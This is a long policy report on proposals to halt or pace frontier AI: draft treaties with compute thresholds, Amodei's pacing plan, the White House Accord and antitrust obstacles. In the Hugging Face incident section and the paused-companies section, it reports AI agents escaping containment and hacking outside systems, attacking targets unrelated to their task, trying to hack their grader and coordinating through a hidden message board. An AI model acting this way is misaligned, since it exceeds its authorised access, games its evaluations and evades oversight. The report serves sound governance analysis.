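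Belfield also concedes that chip controls give people a reason to smuggle chips or find ways to train good models with less computing power. Countries without access might resent a division into haves and have-nots, as they do with nuclear weapons. He accepts that his plan would be much less useful if frontier training stopped depending on huge data centres.

Governments formed a network of safety institutes, which his plan treated as the starting point for the agency. He also expected governments to develop common safeguards at the AI summits, but the summits have since moved away from that subject.

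### A worldwide halt

The strictest and most detailed proposal is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. For each of its fifteen articles, they explain which arms-control treaties they borrowed from. States would promise not to develop superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They would also give up work that leads towards it, because nobody knows how much more progress would produce such a system.

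A developer planning a training run between 10²² FLOP and the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would disclose its code, data and computing power. Inspectors from the United States and China would then both have to approve the run in writing, on site, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities, if anyone could predict them before training.

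By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Governments can't recall these models, but the draft would set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of them.

People could continue to use current AI, and officials could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues still concede that their plan would deprive the world of some benefits and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The losses would be considerable, because a company could not train even a new model on the scale of GPT-4, which dates from 2023 and took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Belfield's figure.

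They think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this, because no other industry is allowed to take such risks. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Someone who thinks the danger is a thousand times smaller could reasonably decide that the benefits outweigh it.

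### How far a hidden cluster could get

Governments would have 120 days to register every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. They would record the location, type and number of the chips, and update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but would need permission to move them. Inspectors would monitor how the chips were used and track new ones from the factory to a declared site.

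Someone with 16 H100s, the most that the draft exempts from registration, would need about two to four years to secretly train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for new models. In 8-bit arithmetic, which is quick but fairly imprecise, an H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Scher and colleagues assume that chips reach half this speed because they spend some of their time waiting for data. Sixteen of them would then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second and finish training in 63 million seconds, or two years. The more precise 16-bit arithmetic is half as fast, so training would take four years.

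The same calculation works for the other limits and for larger clusters:

| Cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP (approval needed above this) | Time to 10²³ FLOP (limit for existing models) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (limit for new models) | When authorities should have found clusters above this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 100 H100s | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
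| 1,000 H100s | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 10,000 H100s | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |

The exemption looks fairly safe for new models, since few people would spend two years training a model that was weak by 2025 standards. It is less safe for existing models, because someone with 16 chips could download a strong one and reach the limit on further training in about ten weeks without having to register. Scher and colleagues accept that the threshold may have to be lowered, perhaps to eight H100s, but finding all the clusters of that size would be even harder.

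The table also shows a gap in the timetable. The draft gives governments 120 days to register all the clusters it covers, but the accompanying plan allows up to two years to find those with fewer than 100 chips. A group with 90 hidden chips would need about four months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so it could do this several times before being found.

### Limits on research

To keep the compute limit effective, the draft would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. An international office would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

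Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this because few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. But they admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers might pursue a new approach to AI unnoticed.

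The closest American precedent for a ban on AI research is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech. It might have in 1979, but the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb. A ban on AI research would raise the same question for a much larger field.

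Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could abuse central control of chips and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, public reporting and control by several countries as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near and a developer could control it. If it is far off, governments would gain new means of surveillance without preventing much. The safeguards would be weakest in countries like China, where citizens can't easily challenge the state in court.

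### Who would run the treaty, and what outsiders would face

The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, initially as its only members. The council would decide by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the treaty day to day. The head of that body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other states could join the treaty and suggest amendments, which the council could reject.

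China would therefore have as much say as the United States, despite being behind. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead". They think the lead is worth little, because a superintelligence that escaped control would be as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other. They differ most on this point from Amodei, who wants democracies to build powerful AI first.

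Countries would have a strong reason to join, because members would not sell AI chips or the machines for making them to outsiders. Non-members could still rent chips in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and visa bans or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage, seize or bomb its AI facilities, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

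Scher and colleagues base the use of force on the right to self-defence in the UN Charter and cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Lawyers disagree about whether self-defence covers an attack on a danger that is still developing, and a treaty can't remove the rights of a state that never joined it. The threat of force would also be far more believable against a small country than against one with nuclear weapons.

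Members could leave with twelve months' notice, but only after handing over or disabling their large clusters and chipmaking equipment, and they would face the same threat of force afterwards. A great power determined to leave would probably ignore these terms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear treaty, and they suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips.

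### Getting there in stages

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign such a treaty soon. They write that "there does not yet exist the political will", and that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025. They therefore sketch a path on which each step prepares the next:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids.
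2. The two governments open secure lines of communication, exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems every year, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, while other countries make their own safety commitments.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the halt to work on alignment and other dangers, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.
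6. States allow the development of superintelligence, using what the researchers have learned.

In this sequence, neither country gives up much until it has some way to check on the other. But the early steps would hardly slow AI development, and the two governments might still be exchanging information when a dangerous system appeared.

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, published a proposal in 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Lifland would reverse the order that Scher and colleagues suggest and have the United States pause before any negotiation. This would slow the leading companies immediately, but the United States would risk part of its lead before China had promised anything.

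Delay has already weakened one of the draft's assumptions. Scher and colleagues would let people keep running existing models because it was not clear in August 2025 that these could contribute much to building superintelligence. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. If current models can substantially speed up AI research, inspectors would also need to monitor how people use them. Scher and colleagues warn that this monitoring would be more intrusive and might become impossible.

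| Proposal | What it would limit | Who would join | Who would decide | Enforcement | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Dangerous uses and behaviours, still to be chosen | Governments in general | Diplomats and scientists | Left open | None planned |
| Superintelligence statement | Development of superintelligence | Left open | Left open | Left open | Scientific consensus and public support |
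| Scholefield and colleagues | Large models that inspectors consider too risky | The United States, China and others | Safety institutes | Governments pause the developer | No date |
| Belfield | Risky training runs and exports of advanced chips | The United States and its allies, probably without China | National regulators and an international agency | No advanced chips for countries that don't comply | No date |
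| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | The United States and China, by consensus | Loss of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, force | When development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

### When a halt should end

A government that expects AI to make its country much richer will want to know how long a halt would last. Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that specifies the conditions for ending its restrictions altogether. They mainly set out how a member can leave.

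Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the limits but leave the details open. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems for years, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work for superintelligence. States would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious global project to carry out the development.

Finke judges such conditions by four criteria. Most importantly, a condition should track the real danger. It should also leave governments enough freedom, be easy to check, and have worked in earlier treaties. No condition does well on all four:

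- **A fixed date.** Everyone can see when it arrives, but the danger may not have passed, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race ahead.
- **A period without AI accidents.** Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause accidents on purpose. A good record with today's models also says little about stronger ones.
- **A joint global AI project.** Any country whose participation was essential could prolong the halt by staying out.
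- **Progress in safety.** This would track the danger best, but experts don't agree on how to measure it.

Finke describes an experiment that shows why safety is hard to measure. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none of them succeeded in all ten test cases. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had succeeded in all ten. If states had relaxed their limits after the first result, they would have relied on a safeguard that didn't hold.

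Finke therefore recommends that states leave the conditions until later. They would first limit training and set up an organisation, which would have five years to propose conditions. These would have to address loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members agreed to study the problem before committing to specific measures. However, he would impose the limits first because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer.

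Finke's plan has the opposite default from the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues. Finke's limits expire unless governments agree to extend them, so a government that wanted to resume development could refuse an extension. The limits in the MIRI draft have no expiry date and the council can lift them only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep them in place. Many governments would probably find Finke's plan easier to sign. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt that anyone can count on it being long enough.

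## The AI companies' own call to slow down

In 2026 people who build frontier models joined campaigners in calling for a slower pace. More than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow down, Dario Amodei proposed a plan, and several of his competitors supported it within hours. Some companies have since paused parts of their work for days or weeks, but none has accepted a limit on its pace that outsiders can enforce.

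### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement that 1,386 people have signed, asks only that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask any company to slow down. With such tools, governments and companies could choose to gain time if AI research began to get out of control.

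The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei. They wrote that they turned to the government because each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that the effort would work only if it was international, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

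The signatories did not define the tools, as the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out. They did not specify how much slower development should be, what would trigger a slowdown or who would decide. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers one definition, which is to control when developers may build AI above a given level of capability, in one country or internationally. The vagueness probably helped attract signatures from competing companies. It also made the statement easy to support, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it without changing their plans for their next models.

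### What the Hugging Face incident changed

The employees based their argument mostly on a forecast. That same month, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which gave supporters of pacing a real incident to cite. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board during months of training, and that OpenAI noticed only after the hack.

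Amodei proposed a slowdown for two reasons, this incident and AI's growing part in its own development. The incident did minimal economic damage, but the agents' behaviour alarmed him. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. He fears, though this is a guess, that within 6 to 12 months, or by September 2027 at the latest, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

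OpenAI could fix its containment without slowing down, so the incident alone doesn't prove the case for pacing. Amodei replies that the problem goes beyond one company, and incidents at other companies support him. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed an incident. When several well-funded companies make the same kind of mistake within a few months, the most likely explanation is that they are building models faster than they can secure them.

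### Amodei's three steps

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed something milder: a regulator like the one for American aviation, which would have independent experts test powerful models and could block unsafe ones. He thought tougher measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but he did not want to get ahead of the evidence. Three months later he had decided that testing was not enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly.

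The plan he published on 12 September has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

**Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and how the finished models behave. Anthropic committed to this immediately and has since begun working with evaluators, including METR. Amodei considers this the key step for verification, because competitors will not trust a company's promise to slow down if no outsider can observe what it does internally.

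**Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". This is the first step that would slow the whole industry. Amodei warned that some forms of such coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

**Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would seek whatever agreements they could verify with authoritarian governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the levels of agreement Amodei has in mind. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Governments might next agree to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest would be a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei compares this limit to the Cold War treaties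 that capped the number of missiles but left each side with a deterrent, and argues that a country would lose little of its strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

The comparison makes the plan look somewhat more workable than it is. The United States and the Soviet Union could keep a deterrent with fewer missiles because each had enough to destroy the other. If AI systems start improving themselves quickly, a country that is a few months behind may have no equivalent deterrent. Negotiators could also count missiles, but they have no agreed unit for AI progress.

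Only the first step has had any practical effect, and it rests on promises that the companies can withdraw.

### How the other companies responded

In *AI*, an investor's newsletter, Parekh (2026) writes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported Amodei within hours. Their support varied a good deal.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and promised to admit them too. He welcomed a federal framework for safety standards but said OpenAI could start without one. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but parts of the plan needed another look. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was more guarded. He backed independent evaluators but wanted companies to spread the benefits of AI faster, and he objected to leaving control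 with "a handful of entities".

Elon Musk agreed that development needs to slow down. He had also signed the 2023 pause letter a few months before announcing xAI, so his signature is a poor guide to what the company will do. Meta's position is less clear. Its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement, but neither White nor Parekh mentions Mark Zuckerberg endorsing Amodei's plan.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed with the call to slow down. He has a commercial interest too, because Nvidia sells the chips that developers buy to keep up with one another.

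On 30 November, the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal. They want the labs to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei would mainly limit how fast AI improves, while Altman and Brockman would set a ceiling and raise it in stages.

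Their competitors were still racing to build more capable AI. One day earlier, Google DeepMind had credited AI self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

In the United States, the heads of the leading labs could end up in court if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

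The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially strict about agreements to limit output, and often condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. A pact among labs to delay their next models, or to train them with less computing power, could closely resemble such an agreement. Customers would get a worse product, or get it later, because the sellers had agreed not to compete. Companies that violate the act face fines of up to $100 million, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years. Customers who lose money can sue for three times their losses.

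Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors can't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition is unsafe. AI companies that agreed to delay models because the race endangers the public would be making a similar argument, though a judge might be more receptive if the danger were a catastrophe.

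The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. They can usually share information about security flaws or develop common tests, because neither reduces what they sell. Agreeing on the date of the next training run is much riskier. Altman was therefore right that OpenAI doesn't need an exemption from competition law to improve its own safety. But if the labs privately agreed to the limits on superintelligence that he and Brockman later proposed, they would probably need an exemption.

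There are several ways around the problem:

- A company can slow down alone, at the risk of losing ground.
- Competitors may jointly ask Congress for a law that applies to all of them, since American courts protect joint lobbying.
- Congress could exempt safety agreements from competition law.
- The Justice Department can announce in advance that it does not intend to challenge a particular agreement. This would not stop customers from suing.

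All but the first depend on the government, which helps to explain why companies that say they want to slow down keep asking Washington to require it. This dependence is also a convenient excuse, because competition law has never stopped a company from delaying its own model.

### The White House Accord

The government responded on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. The text is one page, with a second page for the signatures.

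Mascellino describes the four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should prevent models from entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
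3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks organise their defences against fraud and reckless lending in roughly this way. The structure is sensible, and its third layer is close to Amodei's embedded evaluators, although it apparently requires only an occasional audit.

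None of the accord's four layers concerns the pace of development. A company could find a fault, repair it and go on building more capable models as fast as before. The accord is weaker in this respect than the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to hold back a model if they could not reduce its risks. All six signatories had published safety frameworks by the time of the accord, so they mostly agreed to supervise things they had already promised to do.

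The accord also creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. The meetings give them a politically safe place to talk, but a voluntary accord can't exempt them from competition law if they discuss how to slow down.

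The two sides understood the document differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Anthropic had published proposals for a law in June. According to The Decoder, the law would require companies to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from choosing the most lenient one. The government could block risky models, and federal law would override state laws only if it was at least as strict.

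The draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress was weaker. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They objected mainly that evaluators would not need a licence, that the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

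Of these, the requirement to show an imminent risk is the most serious problem for pacing. The government would have to prove in court that a particular model was about to cause a catastrophe, which testing can rarely establish. The case for slowing down is that nobody can yet tell which models are dangerous, but with the burden of proof on the government, development could continue until somebody can.

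Other legislators were moving towards stricter rules. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November, Representative Lori Trahan released an updated FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal minimum and treat recursive self-improvement as a separate catastrophic risk. California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs.

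### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, is closer to the June proposals than to the leaked bill, and on some points it is stricter than both. He wants a federal law that applies only to companies at or near the frontier and rests on five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a new frontier model each time it starts training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
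2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable, through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A significantly more capable model could not help to build its successors until a waiting period had passed.
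5. **Pacing the frontier.** A model that reached certain levels of capability could not go into training or use unless its safety and security had improved to match.

The first two principles would apply to models that a company has not released, which most existing rules do not cover. A company can run a dangerous model on its own servers for months without releasing it. The agents that hacked Hugging Face, for example, were not a public product.

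Amodei also dropped the positions that had caused most of the trouble in October. His essay, as quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), would let states go further than federal law in most areas and keep companies that obeyed the law liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Anthropic's critics probably had some influence on these changes, but the company has yet to show that its lobbyists will ask for the same things.

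Lifland supports the first three principles and thinks the government should be able to block models, even though its decisions would often be contested. He is less convinced by the fifth. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because a cap doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is safe.

Very little of this binds anyone in the United States yet:

| Proposal | What Anthropic does voluntarily | What US law requires in December 2026 |
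|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Admits them | Nothing |
| Common limits among companies in democracies | Supports them | Nothing, and competition law may forbid them |
| Agreement with authoritarian states | Supports it | Nothing |
| Risk assessments | Publishes risk reports | California and New York require published safety frameworks |
| Outside testing and audits | Works with METR | Nothing yet; Illinois will require audits from January 2028 |
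| Waiting period before a model helps to build the next one | Waits 14 days, as an experiment | Nothing |
| Power to hold back unsafe models | Has paused general releases of new frontier models | No general rule, though the government has restricted some releases |

The last row is odd because the Trump administration opposes new safety rules but has also created what the Center for American Progress calls a secret, de facto licensing system. The administration used export controls against Anthropic and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. It has not published the framework behind these decisions, so developers and the public can't tell what would get a model blocked.

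### What the companies have paused

OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after they disclosed their agents' break-ins in July, and largely resumed once they strengthened their safeguards. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its training on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). It paused again in September, after an internal model bypassed security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the second pause from 20 September to 1 October.

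These pauses show that a frontier company can stop for a while without collapsing, which some people had doubted. But OpenAI decided by itself when to stop and when to resume, and it paused to repair its containment, not to give the rest of the world time to catch up.

Anthropic's delay was different because no incident had caused it. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November until at least January, to protect them better against theft and improve their alignment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research into more capable ones, though safety and security researchers may use it immediately.

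Amodei called the six-week postponement "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It is substantial for Anthropic's competitive position but may do little to slow AI. In Lifland's forecasting model, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's researchers keep working on better methods in the meantime. He thinks the real delay would be slightly longer. The 14-day wait should have a larger effect if Anthropic continues it, because it applies to each new model. Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

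The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14-day delay and the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require to pressure from investors and competitors. But investors didn't seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or welcomed a company that looked careful. Either way, the reaction suggests that Anthropic could have waited longer than 14 days.

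### Whose interests pacing would serve

Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). He means that a company is shaping the rules to benefit itself. Vice President Vance had given a similar warning in Paris.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, gives the fullest version of this argument. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors when it asked everyone to slow down and which wants the government to require tests and audits that it already carries out. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Altman did postpone OpenAI's listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion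 from private investors at the time.

Some of the details count against Karpf's view. Rules that apply only at the frontier would spare small companies the expense of complying, so the rules would not protect Anthropic from start-ups in the usual way. A waiting period would hurt the leader most, because its models advance the frontier. A fixed ceiling on capabilities would give more reason for suspicion, since it could stop others from overtaking the companies that had already reached it. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors whether or not the controls made AI safer.

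The companies' motives are therefore a good reason to examine each rule and to have people outside the companies write the rules, but they are little evidence of whether the danger is real. The UN's scientific panel, which does not sell AI models, is also worried about loss of control.

Anthropic also has critics who think it is doing far too little. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from the company in September over safety, spoke to them. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

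### Can companies police themselves?

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. Without that power, he expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators on ordinary salaries would be tempted to apply and might avoid offending a future employer.

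Recent events support his scepticism. Basu, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Three of the accord's four layers rely on people inside a company or on its board, whose warnings are of little use if executives can ignore them. White reports that Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the British AI Security Institute for testing. It did so around the time Amodei was asking every developer to let outsiders in.

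However, METR, one of the evaluators, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, an awkward finding for the company because it strengthened the case for regulating it. Amodei's November principles would also make evaluators' access compulsory rather than voluntary. If Congress passed them, Karpf's comparison with Enron would lose much of its force. Until then, Karpf has the stronger argument, because Anthropic can still ask its evaluators to leave.

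### What the extra time would be for

Delay is useful only if researchers use the extra time. Amodei wants them to improve interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), tighten security at the labs, and build models whose alignment they can trust more.

Anthropic's delay is an early example of how a company uses the time. It has moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior researchers. According to The Straits Times, it has also repaired over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems. These repairs are useful, and judging by their number, a company can overlook many flaws when it is in a hurry.

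Alignment is harder than fixing security holes. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei treats it as a matter of running a careful company, and that Amodei asserts with little argument that good choices will make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that careful work solves most problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, researchers need new ideas, and nobody can plan to have those by January.

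The disagreement about how long the work will take does not undermine the case for starting it, because a year would at least be a beginning even if Amodei is wrong to think it enough. The greater danger is that a company uses the time to make minor improvements to its existing safeguards and then declares itself ready. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it will make that judgement itself.

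## What a speed limit on AI would measure

An agreement to slow AI down has to limit something the parties can measure. The easiest quantities to count, such as the operations in a training run, are only loosely related to what a model can do. Others, such as how much AI research is done by AI, are more directly related to the danger, but they are hard to define and the companies hold nearly all the data. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, writes that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice. He expects governments to try it anyway, and to choose a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one.

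| Quantity | What someone counts | Who holds the data | How a company could evade a limit | What the limit leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used to train one model | The developer and its cloud provider | Split the work between several models or sites | Better algorithms, and computing power spent on answering |
| Pretraining loss | How badly a model predicts unseen text | The developer | Worsen the score without weakening the model | Everything a model learns in later training |
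| Capability scores | Results on many tests | The developer, and outside testers once a model is public | Train the model to do badly on tests | Abilities that no test covers |
| AI's share of research | Tasks or code that AI handles | The developer | Have people sign off work that AI did | Progress from human ideas and extra chips |
| Research compute | Chip-hours spent on improving capabilities | The developer and its cloud provider | Label the work as safety research, or use undeclared chips | Better use of the hours that remain |
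| Waiting periods | Days between training a model and using or releasing it | The developer | Improve models in steps too small to count | Research done with older models |

### Why a fixed compute cap loosens

Training compute is the only one of these quantities that governments already use in law, as in the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It is fairly easy to calculate from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of each operation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates this gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year.

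Effective compute is the number of operations a developer would have needed, with the original methods, to get the same result. Under a fixed cap it grows as follows:

effective compute after *t* years = cap × 6ᵗ

The same cap therefore permits six times as much effective compute after one year, 36 times as much after two and 216 times as much after three. If governments set a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could stay within it two years later and build a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the cap was set. To hold effective compute to the original limit, governments would have to lower the cap to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by then. At this rate, improved methods would make up the thousandfold difference between the strictest and loosest bans that researchers have proposed in less than four years.

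Efficiency might rise more slowly under a cap, because researchers test many new methods in large training runs that the cap would forbid. But small experiments would continue, which is why the MIRI draft restricts algorithmic research as well as compute.

Anthropic's models suggest that a compute threshold can miss frontier systems. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, as saying that many took far less. Belfield's plan, in which companies would notify a regulator before training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP, would have missed most of these models. Outsiders had usually overestimated the compute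 used, so a government relying on public estimates would not have known that the plan missed them.

Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model after training. Since 2024 developers have improved their models partly by letting them reason for longer before they answer. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most frontier AI laws assumed models would become more capable through larger training runs, just as companies were turning to methods like this one. A cap on training compute would not stop a company from running the same model for ten times as long on a hard research problem.

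### How well a model predicts text

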